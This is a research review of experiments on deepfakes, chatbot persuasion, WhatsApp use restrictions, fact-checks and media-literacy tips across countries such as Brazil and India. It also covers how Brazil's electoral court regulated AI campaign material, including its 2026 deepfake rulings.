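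In *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested fake scandals on 5,750 Americans. More than 40% of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but people were about as likely to believe the same story in text or audio. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI adds little to older methods of deception.

Each of these studies covered a single Western country, so they can't show whether the same deepfake would have a different effect elsewhere. Their videos also date from around 2020, so the results may be out of date. Muhtadi and Wihardja's Indonesian survey used more recent fakes from a real campaign, but it measured whether people believed them, not whether they affected votes. None of these studies tested the effect of a relative forwarding the video to a family group.

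### India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria

A limited search found no experiments on whether AI persuades voters in India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria, though some may exist, particularly in local journals and languages. The chatbot studies with the clearest results come from the US, Canada, the UK and Poland.

The closest study with Indian participants tested fact-checking. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed about 2,200 people in India, the US and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. A chatbot that questioned them about the evidence slightly improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A week later the advantage had disappeared, and in India the ability of people who had used the chatbot had declined relative to that of people who received no correction.

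Of the 384 Indians assigned to the chatbot, 377 talked to it. Jaidka and colleagues also cite an experiment with 894 people in the US and India in which some received political information from a chatbot and others read the same content as a list. The chatbot users felt they had learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation. These results suggest that talking to a chatbot can influence how Indians judge information, but a change in their ability to recognise misinformation cannot be used to estimate a shift towards a candidate.

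### From a paid survey to an election

The direction of the chatbot effect is more likely to carry over to other countries than its size. Open conversations moved people towards the chatbot's side in all four countries, for candidates of the left and right and on hundreds of issues, so it would be surprising if they had no effect on Indians or Brazilians. The size is harder to predict, because it varied about threefold between the American and Polish elections even though the experiments had nearly the same design.

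Several factors could make AI's persuasive effect larger or smaller elsewhere. Rand told Scientific American that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. Trust in AI may also matter, but the evidence is weak. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

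Literacy is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The British researchers recruited fluent English speakers online and excluded anyone who failed a writing test, so their data provide no estimate for voters who have difficulty reading. For many such voters in India, the relevant treatment would be a phone call. The AI calls that Indian parties made also differ from an ordinary chatbot because the party starts the conversation. None of these experiments tested such calls.

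Survey shifts also exaggerate what a campaign could achieve. Participants gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, usually answered the questions straight afterwards and heard from no rival chatbot in between. Nawrocki beat Trzaskowski in Poland's presidential runoff in June 2025 by about 370,000 votes, so about 185,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result. If one in ten changed their vote after a conversation, about 1.85 million Nawrocki voters would have needed to talk to a chatbot arguing for Trzaskowski just before voting. If they talked to it earlier and only a third of the changes lasted until election day, the number rises to about 5.5 million, more than half of everyone who voted for Nawrocki.

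People rarely start such conversations themselves. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. About one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

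## Field experiments that cut people's use of WhatsApp

Researchers who run an experiment on people's own phones during a campaign can include the relatives and group chats that survey experiments leave out. But they can't easily choose at random who uses WhatsApp, because nearly everyone already does. In surveys of 7,000 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, 94% of mobile internet users had the app installed (Caribou, *WhatsApp and Women's Livelihoods*, 2026). The few without it are unusual, so giving it to them would reveal little about everyone else.

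Researchers therefore pay a random half of a group of users to use an app less, then compare them with the other half. In studies of Facebook, people usually deactivate their accounts, but that is much harder with WhatsApp. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues point out in *WhatsApp increases users' exposure to false rumors* that Brazilians also use it to do business and pay bills, and many low-income women in the countries Caribou surveyed earn money through it. People willing to give it up for a month would not represent other users well. *WhatsApp with India; WhatsApp with India*, a plan from the University of British Columbia, would have paid people in West Bengal to delete the app for two months before a regional election. Two other projects restricted only part of people's WhatsApp use.

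### Three weeks without videos in Brazil

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Brazilians gave up images, videos and audio on WhatsApp, the formats in which most viral rumours travel there. Participants turned off automatic downloads in the app, so that media wouldn't load until they tapped on it, and agreed not to tap. Text messages arrived as usual. The restriction lasted three weeks and ended three days after the first round of the presidential election on 2 October 2022.

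In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024), Facebook adverts drew 1,947 respondents. The team invited 1,135 of them, and 773 enrolled. The control group followed the same rules as the treatment group, but for only three days, so people in both groups had accepted the task. Participants sent screenshots of WhatsApp's storage figures, which showed whether they were still downloading media.

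A few days after the vote, participants saw eight headlines, of which four were true and four were false rumours that fact-checkers had examined during the campaign. They said whether they had come across each one and whether they thought it was true. The restricted group recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours than the control group. If recall follows a bell curve, about 65% of the control group recalled more false rumours than the average restricted participant did. Recall of true headlines also fell, but by much less.

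Participants whose WhatsApp use was restricted were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The restriction also did not measurably change how they felt about people who voted for the other candidate, how willing they were to deal with those voters, or how far apart the two sides were on issues such as abortion and gun control.

The result on belief does not measure how many people believed the rumours before the survey, because the survey itself showed them to people who had never heard them. Suppose 40% of the control group and 25% of the restricted group had heard a rumour, and half of all people believe it once they hear it. Before the survey, 20% of the control group and 12.5% of the restricted group would have believed it. In the survey, half of each group would call it true, and the restriction would seem to have had no effect. The restriction may therefore have kept some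 people from acquiring a false belief without making anyone better at recognising false rumours.

The average also hides a difference between users. Those who had reported receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. Ventura and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the trial, so it needs repeating. But if it is right, the average of roughly zero depends on the mix of users in the sample. Say the restriction improves accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations among heavy receivers and lowers it by 0.2 among everyone else. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero. In a country where 70% are heavy receivers, it is

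0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.08.

The trial was also small. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) said in *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* that it could not detect small to moderate effects on attitudes. With 700 people in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.15 standard deviations either way. For comparison, Brazil's 2026 runoff would have gone the other way if 1.78% of voters had switched sides. In an evenly split electorate, that is a change of about 0.04 standard deviations in vote choice, far too small for this trial to detect.

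### India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024

Most of the same researchers ran a second trial before three elections in 2024, partly to get a larger sample (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*). They asked some participants to avoid media, as in 2022, and others to limit their total time on WhatsApp. Each restriction lasted four weeks and had its own control group, which followed the same rule for three days.

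The time limit was 10 minutes a day according to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* and the University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA*, but Majumdar and colleagues gave it as 5 minutes in their May 2025 talk. Anyone repeating the trial would need to know which limit was used, and a null result would be more informative under the stricter one.

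| Country | Election | Enrolled | Final sample | Rough margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | National, April–June | 678 | 653 | ±0.22 |
| South Africa | National, May | 820 | 742 | ±0.20 |
| Brazil | Local, October | 928 | 825 | ±0.19 |
| All three | | 2,426 | 2,220 | ±0.12 |

The margins are in standard deviations, and each applies to a single restriction. They assume groups of equal size and no adjustment for people's earlier answers. Such an adjustment would narrow the margins somewhat.

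Across the three countries, participants under the restrictions saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but they also kept up less well with real news. Their ability to judge headlines did not change. Their attitudes to parties, ethnic or religious groups, party leaders and policies did not change either, although the researchers had predicted less polarization.

Participants did report feeling better, especially those who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. Some of the reported improvement may be due to money. According to Ventura, everyone could earn $15 for surveys and screenshots, but only people who kept to the four-week restriction received another $45.

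Results for single countries are scarcer. In October 2024, before the Brazilian data were available, Ventura presented early findings from India and South Africa. Effects on polarization were mostly null, except for identity-based prejudice in India. That exception could be important in a country where some campaign material attacked Muslims. It could also be chance, since twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold produce one false positive on average. With a margin of about 0.2 in each country, the trial is too imprecise to show whether Indians and South Africans respond differently.

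### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The American trials were much larger. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram.

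The same project had published its political results in 2024. Polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports on a deactivation trial during France's 2022 presidential election. People who deactivated Facebook felt slightly better and knew less about the news, as in earlier studies. Across all these studies combined, well-being improved by 0.05 standard deviations. Majumdar and colleagues count the French and American trials among several that changed what people saw without changing their political attitudes.

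Another experiment on the list of null results changed people's Facebook feeds without taking them off the platform. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes how researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 American users in 2020. The users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims, did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

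The Facebook and WhatsApp trials restricted different things. Deactivating Facebook removes everything on it, while a WhatsApp user in Brazil who stops opening videos can still read every political text message. The three-country trial is a better basis for comparing countries because participants in India, South Africa and Brazil followed the same rules.

### Less exposure, little change in attitudes

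The two findings don't transfer equally well. Exposure to rumours should fall wherever they spread as images and videos, because people who don't open these will see fewer rumours. The size of the fall will depend on how many rumours circulate and whether people also see them elsewhere. Neither WhatsApp trial included Indonesia, but restricting people's use of images and videos there would very likely reduce their exposure to rumours too.

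The finding that attitudes did not change is harder to generalize. It has held up in the US and France, twice in Brazil, and in the combined data from India, South Africa and Brazil, so large effects within a few weeks are unlikely, at least in democracies. But each null result is compatible with small effects in either direction, and the margins of error are widest in the countries where WhatsApp matters most.

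Ventura calls the evidence from Facebook deactivation mixed. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, four weeks away from Facebook made Americans somewhat less polarized on political issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook during the week of the Srebrenica genocide commemoration ended up with more negative views of other ethnic groups, possibly because they lost their main contact with those groups. If so, the effect of leaving a platform depends on whom people would otherwise talk to, which differs between Bosnia and Brazil, and between towns within Bosnia.

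National conditions could also matter. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found more online hostility in the less democratic and less economically equal ones. Cutting people's use should therefore spare them more hostility there. A survey of this kind can't show whether their attitudes would then change.

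*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries are to reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers plan to measure news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes to other groups and well-being, and to test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* accepted the design before data collection, so it can't reject the paper for finding no effect. The team scheduled the fieldwork for 2026 and had published no results by early December. It has kept its pilot results private because it wants other people to predict the outcome. Separating the effects of inequality from those of weak democracy may still be hard, because the trial covers only 23 countries and the three national characteristics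 tend to go together.

### What a trial on individuals misses

The trials lasted only three or four weeks. Someone who has spent years in a party's WhatsApp groups won't lose the opinions they formed there after a month without videos, so the trials measure the effect of a campaign's last few weeks of messages, not the effect of having WhatsApp at all.

The participants also had to agree to take part. In the American deactivation study, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, according to a passage from the paper that Reason (2025) quotes. The WhatsApp trials recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms and needed people willing to limit their WhatsApp use for pay. An organiser who runs twenty party groups is unlikely to do that for $60, yet the behaviour of organisers and their most active members might matter most.

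Other people keep using WhatsApp, so a participant who doesn't open a video may still hear about it from someone who did. This makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. Participants can also switch to another app. David Lazer, a co-author of the American study, told Northeastern University that people who left Facebook or Instagram moved to other social media.

These experiments subtract one group's average from the other's, so they miss effects on a whole community that both groups share. If a rumour leads members of a WhatsApp group to turn on their Muslim neighbours, the whole neighbourhood feels the consequences, including participants who never opened the message. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that interactions between users produce feedback and effects on the whole system, and that researchers should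 not treat randomised trials as the only sound evidence of causes.

Parties also use WhatsApp groups to recruit volunteers and get supporters to the polls. Majumdar and colleagues do not list turnout among their outcomes, and Brazil would be a poor place to study it because voting is compulsory for most adults there. Researchers can learn more about such effects by adding people to groups than by restricting their use of WhatsApp. According to VoxDev's summary, an Indian experiment that added people to groups found that the groups can improve voters' knowledge but may also make their political preferences more polarized. This is some reason to doubt that restricting WhatsApp use for four weeks reveals all the effects of groups.

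### If AI material becomes common

Neither WhatsApp trial measured AI content separately. The Brazilian one ended in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants could have avoided almost no AI-made rumours. For the 2024 Indian trial, donated chats from Uttar Pradesh allow a rough estimate. They contained about one political AI image for every four donors over five months, or one for every 23 donors over four weeks. At the four-week rate, the group that avoided media would have missed around seven political AI images in total, assuming the trial's four groups were equal in size, with about 160 people in each. Videos would add to that, but the trial can't show whether AI images in particular change attitudes.

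The experiments are relevant to how much the volume of misleading material matters. If AI mostly produces more of the same kinds of rumours, and a moderate cut in exposure changes attitudes little over a few weeks, then a moderate increase should also change them little. This is a reason not to expect a modest rise in AI content to transform an election in Brazil or India, and the evidence for it comes from those countries rather than from Europe.

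The argument weakens as the increase grows. Suppose a flood of AI material raised people's recall of false rumours by a full standard deviation, more than two and a half times the change in the 2022 trial. If attitudes respond in proportion, and the trial's estimate was zero with a margin of 0.15, the data would still allow an effect of up to

0.15 / 0.38 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

in either direction. That is about as large as the effect of an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The true effect is probably much smaller, since voters can only take in so much, but the reason for thinking so is Simon and Altay's argument about limited attention and not the WhatsApp data.

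AI could also change what circulates on WhatsApp rather than how much. A chatbot posing as a group member and replying to objections for weeks would be a different treatment from the recycled videos that participants in Brazil avoided in 2022. A convincing fake recording released two days before a vote would also be different, because its effect would depend on whether anyone corrected it in time.

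## Experiments on corrections and media literacy repeated across countries

A fake recording does less damage if voters soon learn that it is fake. Calabrese and Müller credit the EU's resilience partly to fact-checking. In the formula for votes moved, *c* is the share of switchers that corrections win back. Researchers have repeated the same experiment in richer and poorer countries more often for corrections than for any other link. These experiments record what people believe or would share, not how they vote, so none of them measures *c*.

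### Fact-checks on three continents

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, academics at two American universities, ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK and published the results in 2021. The fact-checking organisations Full Fact, Africa Check and Chequeado helped start the project, according to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021). They had an obvious interest in a positive result, though Full Fact says the results were to be published whatever the outcome.

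Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks on subjects such as Covid-19, climate change and the economy. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing a false claim raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

The five-point scale spans four points, so 0.59 is about 15% of its range. Coppock and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in the US, where they tested 21 pieces of misinformation during the last two months of the 2020 campaign and fact-checks lowered false beliefs by 10.5 points out of 100. Fact-checks therefore seem to work in Nigeria and South Africa too, not only in the countries where researchers usually test them, but it is less certain that they work equally well. Only two of the 22 fact-checks ran in all four countries, so for the other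 20, a difference between Nigerians and Britons could come from the claims themselves.

However, correcting a belief may not change a vote. Coppock and colleagues found that fact-checks barely changed political attitudes. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* describes simultaneous experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in November 2022. Fact-checks of pro-invasion claims made people less likely to believe the claims but did not change their views of the war.

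These results are partly reassuring, because if beliefs about a single claim have little influence on attitudes, most fakes won't change many votes. But the results also suggest that if a fake does turn someone against a candidate, learning the truth may not win that person back.

### Corrections from other users

In a private group, a correction has to come from a member. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested a similar kind of correction on Facebook posts. They showed nine real posts about Covid-19, six of them false, to 1,000 internet users each in Brazil, India and the UK. Some participants saw short comments from other users debunking four of the false posts, others saw similar comments with links to a news organisation's fact-checks, and a control group saw no comments.

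| Country | Fall in belief, comment only | Fall in belief, comment with link | Fall with link, as a share of initial belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 0.01 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.10 | 7% |
| India | 0.08 | 0.16 | 11% |

The falls in belief are in points on a scale from 0 to 3. Only the Indian result with a link was statistically significant, and the differences between countries were not. British participants believed so little of the misinformation to begin with that a correction could not lower their belief much. The three results with a link are much closer together when measured as a share of initial belief.

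These effects are far smaller than those in Porter and Wood's experiments. The comments were short, and participants couldn't open the links. The commenters were also strangers, so the experiment didn't test whether people would take more notice of comments from a relative.

### Media-literacy tips in the US and India

A fact-check deals with one claim, while media-literacy training is supposed to help people judge claims that nobody has checked yet. In April 2017, Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines that sound unbelievable. WhatsApp later published a version of the tips in Indian and Pakistani newspapers.

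*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips on one American and two Indian samples. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4. Discernment is the average rating of mainstream headlines minus the average rating of false ones, so it rises only if people get better at telling the two apart.

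| | US, online | India, online | India, face to face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 4,907 people chosen to resemble the US population; 32% graduates | 3,273 Hindi speakers; 76% graduates; 90% used WhatsApp | 3,744 voters in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh; 6% graduates; 11% used WhatsApp |
| Treatment | Ten tips on a screen | Six adapted tips on a screen | Six adapted tips from an interviewer |
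| Outcome | Ratings of headlines that looked like Facebook posts | Ratings of headlines in plain text | Ratings of headlines that an interviewer read aloud |
| Context | Just after the 2018 midterm elections | During the 2019 national election | Same election, in four constituencies with high religious polarisation |
| Share who believed false headlines | Fell from 32% to 24% | Fell from 49% to 44% | About 62%, with or without tips |
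| Gain in discernment | 0.146 points | 0.063 points | None detected |

The gain in the American sample was still measurable about three weeks later, though it had shrunk by roughly two-thirds. The gain in the Indian online sample had disappeared by the second survey.

Comprehension may explain most of the difference between the two online samples. About 66% of Americans who received the tips could answer questions about them afterwards, compared with 28% of online Indians. Guess and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.223 points in the US and 0.221 in India among people who understood the tips, assuming that the tips did nothing for anyone else. The match is partly luck, since the Indian estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17, but it suggests that the tips helped Indians who understood them about as much as they helped Americans who did.

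Comprehension is a step between treatment and outcome, as belief was in the earlier deepfake example. If the effect depends on comprehension, a researcher in Brazil could learn a lot just by testing how many people understand the tips.

### Possible reasons for the rural result

Both Indian surveys were in Hindi and took place during the same election, so neither language nor national institutions can explain why only the online sample improved. Local conditions might explain it, since Guess and colleagues chose the four constituencies partly because they expected more demand for rumours there.

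The populations were very different. People who have never used WhatsApp have had little practice judging online headlines and may not see what the tips are for. In an exploratory comparison, the tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both samples, which supports this explanation. But only about 400 people in the rural sample used the app, so the estimate is very imprecise.

The treatment and the outcome measure also changed. Listening to six tips is harder than reading them at one's own pace, and people may be reluctant to tell a visitor that the headline she has just read out is false. Rural respondents said they believed more headlines of every kind, including 72% of mainstream ones, compared with 63% in the online control group. Their answers may reflect politeness or what they really thought.

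All these things changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. To do that, researchers could interview WhatsApp users in person and show half of them the tips on a screen.

The contrast between the Indian samples is also weaker than it first looks. The tips' effect on belief in false headlines clearly differed between them, but their effect on discernment differed by 0.057 points, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the two samples may have gained equally in discernment. These results don't establish that media literacy works for educated Indians and not for rural ones.

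### An hour at home and four months at school

A field experiment in neighbouring Bihar makes unfamiliarity with WhatsApp a less convincing explanation. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) reports on 1,224 people in the city of Gaya during the 2019 election, all of whom had their own phone, internet access and WhatsApp. Interviewers visited them at home for up to an hour. They demonstrated how to trace a picture's origin with a reverse image search, showed people the fact-checking site Alt News, and went through four false political stories. A control group learned about plastic pollution instead.

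About two weeks later, people who had received the lesson were no better on average at identifying false stories. The delay matters because the online Indian participants in the other study had also lost their gain by the second survey. When interviewers asked about two of the debunked stories at the end of the lesson, fewer than 5% thought either was true, so the lesson may have worked briefly. Participants also had limited room to improve, since they correctly identified 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average.

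The average combines opposite results for supporters and non-supporters of the ruling BJP. In Badrinathan's 2020 working paper, the lesson led non-supporters to identify 0.28 more of the false stories that favoured the party, and led supporters to identify 0.14 fewer. At these estimates, the average would be zero in a sample with two supporters for every non-supporter, and positive in a sample with a smaller share of supporters. Such backfire effects are rare in American research, and Badrinathan warns that this one needs replication. If it is real, the lesson's average effect depends on which parties people support, so an estimate from Gaya can't be assumed to hold in a state where the BJP is weak.

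A later experiment shows that teaching can work in Bihar. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a course for 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. A state government agency offered it as an official course, with four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks and homework in between. Pupils in the control villages studied conversational English.

The course improved pupils' ability to tell true from false information, and their decisions about what to share, by 0.32 standard deviations. Four months after it ended, they were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political news, although the classes had covered only health. Their parents had improved too. Only about one pupil in ten owned a mobile phone, so pupils evidently don't need to own one to learn to judge information.

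Amar and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because they were too short and poorly adapted to local conditions. That is plausible, but the course also had younger participants, trained instructors and the authority of the state. A party or election commission could not run such a course in the last weeks of a campaign, so the hour-long lesson is the more relevant result for a fake that appears two days before a vote.

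### The same headlines in 16 countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, used the same headlines in every country, which solved one problem with cross-country comparisons. They could do this because people in every country had heard similar false claims about Covid-19 during the pandemic. The 34,286 participants included people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, but not Indonesia.

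One group saw four of Facebook's tips and then said how likely they were to share each headline. Another group first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, to get them thinking about accuracy. Both treatments widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. The accuracy prompt had about twice the effect of the tips.

The effect of the prompt varied significantly between countries, but the effect of the tips did not. The prompt worked best where people were good at recognising false headlines but still willing to share them. Across the 16 countries, the correlation between that gap and the prompt's effect was 0.76. Part of this correlation may be artificial, because the researchers subtracted the same control group's results to calculate both numbers, so random error in that group pushes them in the same direction. The gap is still a useful moderator because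 researchers can measure it in a new country before trying the prompt there.

The prompt is based on the assumption that people already have the skill but aren't using it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the 40-country meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite, supports this assumption for most people in such studies. The assumption is less clearly true in India, where participants in the 16-country experiment believed the false headlines more than twice as much as Britons did.

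The finding about tips is compatible with the rural Indian result. Arechar and colleagues recruited social media users, who in some countries were better educated than the general population. These users resemble the online Indians who benefited from the tips much more than the villagers who didn't. The outcome also differed, because Arechar and colleagues measured what people said they would share rather than what they believed.

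### Doubting what is true

Tips can also make people doubt accurate news. Online Indians who received them were 5 percentage points less likely to believe a false headline, but also 3 points less likely to believe a mainstream one. If a share *q* of what people see is false, the tips change the share they judge correctly by

5*q* − 3(1 − *q*) percentage points.

This is positive only if more than three-eighths of the material is false. Among images in the political WhatsApp groups that Garimella and Eckles studied, the share was about 13%. At that rate, the tips would make people's judgements about 2 points *less* accurate overall. (Images are not headlines, and believing a dangerous rumour may be worse than doubting several true stories.)

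The American results were better because the tips mainly reduced belief in headlines that already seemed implausible, whereas Indians surveyed online became more sceptical of all headlines. Guess and colleagues used data on what Americans read online to estimate that the tips would raise the share of stories people judged correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports the same kind of trade-off in experiments with about 6,100 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong.

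None of these experiments tested AI labels or deepfake warnings, but they give some idea of what to expect. A label on a particular video resembles a fact-check, so it should reduce belief among people who notice and understand it. Some people won't, just as some Indonesians thought the Suharto speech was authentic even though it was labelled. A general warning that any recording could be fake is more like the media literacy tips. It may protect people from deepfakes but also increase the liar's dividend.

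### Getting a correction into a private group

In nearly all these experiments, researchers showed participants the correction or the tips. During an election, *c* also depends on how many of the people who saw the fake see the correction. Suppose a fake makes 100,000 people switch candidates, and the correction persuades half of those who read it to switch back. If 80% read it, 60,000 votes remain switched, compared with 97,500 if only 5% read it.

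Altay and colleagues note that few people look for fact-checks on their own. In discussions before the Gaya experiment, only a minority knew that India had fact-checking websites, and even fewer could name one. Badrinathan didn't measure whether participants used the site or the image search after the interviewers left.

Fact-checkers can work around WhatsApp's encryption by sending fact-checks through the app itself. In a South African trial, researchers encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months, as text messages or podcasts. Participants got better at telling true political and health claims from false ones. The effect was larger when the researchers paid them to follow the fact-checks, which suggests that lack of attention was a bigger obstacle than encryption. Short texts and empathetic podcasts both worked well, but participants' choice of news sources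 changed little.

Tiplines reply to users who already doubt a message and send it in. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, for example, accepts clips on WhatsApp. People who believed a video have no reason to ask about it, so the reply reaches them only if the user posts it in the group where the video appeared. The reply is then a correction from another user, and in the experiment in Brazil, India and the UK, such corrections had small effects. Adding a link to a professional fact-check did not make them significantly more effective.

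## How courts, election authorities and platforms responded

Unlike fact-checkers, courts can order a platform to delete a video, punish the candidate who posted it or cancel the vote. If such institutions were weaker outside Europe, fakes might do more damage there. But an authority can be weak because it lacks legal power, acts too late, favours one side or can't reach the chats where a fake is spreading, and it may have only some of these weaknesses. Brazil's electoral court has powers over AI campaign material that no EU institution had in June 2024. Romania, an EU member, cancelled a presidential election after its authorities had missed a covert campaign.

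### Brazil's rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. In February 2024 it required labels on AI campaign material and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. The ban, as the TSE quoted it in a 2026 ruling, covers the image or voice of any living, dead or fictitious person, even with permission. A candidate who breaks it can lose their registration or, if already elected, their office. Under this rule, the authorised AI speeches of Karunanidhi in India and Imran Khan in Pakistan would probably have been illegal.

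Regional courts used the rules during the local elections that October to stop manipulated content from spreading. Courts took much longer to decide a case against Evandro Leitão, who won the mayoral runoff in the north-eastern city of Fortaleza by about 11,000 votes. He had used altered images and voices that made international public figures seem to endorse him. The regional court ruled in his favour, a TSE judge reversed that decision, and the full TSE unanimously rejected his appeal on 8 May 2026, more than 18 months after the vote. The TSE applied the ban whether or not the material could have misled voters.

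The court tightened its rules before the 2026 general election. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges adopted unanimously in March, added several:

- From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Platforms share liability if they fail to remove unlabelled or banned AI content immediately. Once they know of an order against one post, they must also remove copies of it.
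- If manipulation is too difficult for the complainant to prove, a judge can require the publisher to show that the content is lawful and explain how they used AI.
- Chatbots may not rank or recommend candidates, even if a user asks.

The blackout seems designed for cases like Slovakia's, where fake recordings appeared two days before the vote. But those recordings would have been illegal in Brazil at any time, and an anonymous forger who ignores that ban will probably ignore the blackout too. The blackout's main advantage is that platforms only have to check whether a late video is new, AI-made and shows a public figure, not whether it is deceptive. However, it also stops a candidate from publishing an honest, labelled AI translation of a speech.

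Under article 33, these campaign rules do not apply to messages that individuals send by consent in private or in restricted groups. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the wording makes such groups seem immune to electoral law. The electoral lawyer Alberto Rollo welcomed the change in the burden of proof but doubted that forensic experts could always settle a dispute before the campaign ended.

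### The Bolsonaro avatar

On 25 July 2026, an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio at their party's convention. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest and barred from communicating with the public. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* that the avatar was presented openly as a simulation. Lula's coalition argued that it still broke the rules on synthetic content, and Flávio's campaign replied that a clearly labelled simulation was not a deepfake.

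Senior judges disagreed in public. Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president, suggested that harmless AI material could be acceptable. Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court warned that the avatar could violate the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026), some judges feared that Moraes's intervention would harm efforts to fight false news before the election.

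In late August, André Mendonça, a judge on Brazil's electoral court (TSE), proposed defining a deepfake by whether the content could pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*). The court adopted a similar test on 1 September. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists three conditions for an illegal deepfake: the content is synthetic, it is realistic enough to confuse voters, and it creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. Stylised avatars, unrealistic caricatures and technical improvements to sound or picture don't count.

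The court also decided, by five votes to two, that the ban covers only campaign advertising, as Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) reports. It held by four to three that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement there into early campaigning, and rejected the complaint about the avatar by the same margin. The three dissenters thought the video became illegal once the party streamed it on social media. One of them, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, also rejected the realism test, in line with the Fortaleza ruling he had written in May, from which the majority departed.

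Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, says the avatar didn't qualify as a deepfake. Terra gives a narrower account, in which the majority imposed no penalty because the party had used the avatar at a convention before the official campaign. The case therefore didn't settle whether a realistic avatar with a clear label would be legal in an advert.

The vote is hard to explain by partisanship alone, because the four judges in the majority included two whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, and one whom Lula had appointed, Dias Toffoli. The more obvious problem was that campaigns learned what the ban meant only 33 days before the first round.

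### What happened in October

Many people ignored the labelling rule. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports that an observatory run by two Brazilian research groups found that nearly two-thirds of AI political posts from January to mid-August lacked a label. About 60% of the 413 items the observatory analysed were satire. A later count by Lupa, reported by The Rio Times, put the unlabelled share at 54%. The two projects chose their posts differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that enforcement improved.

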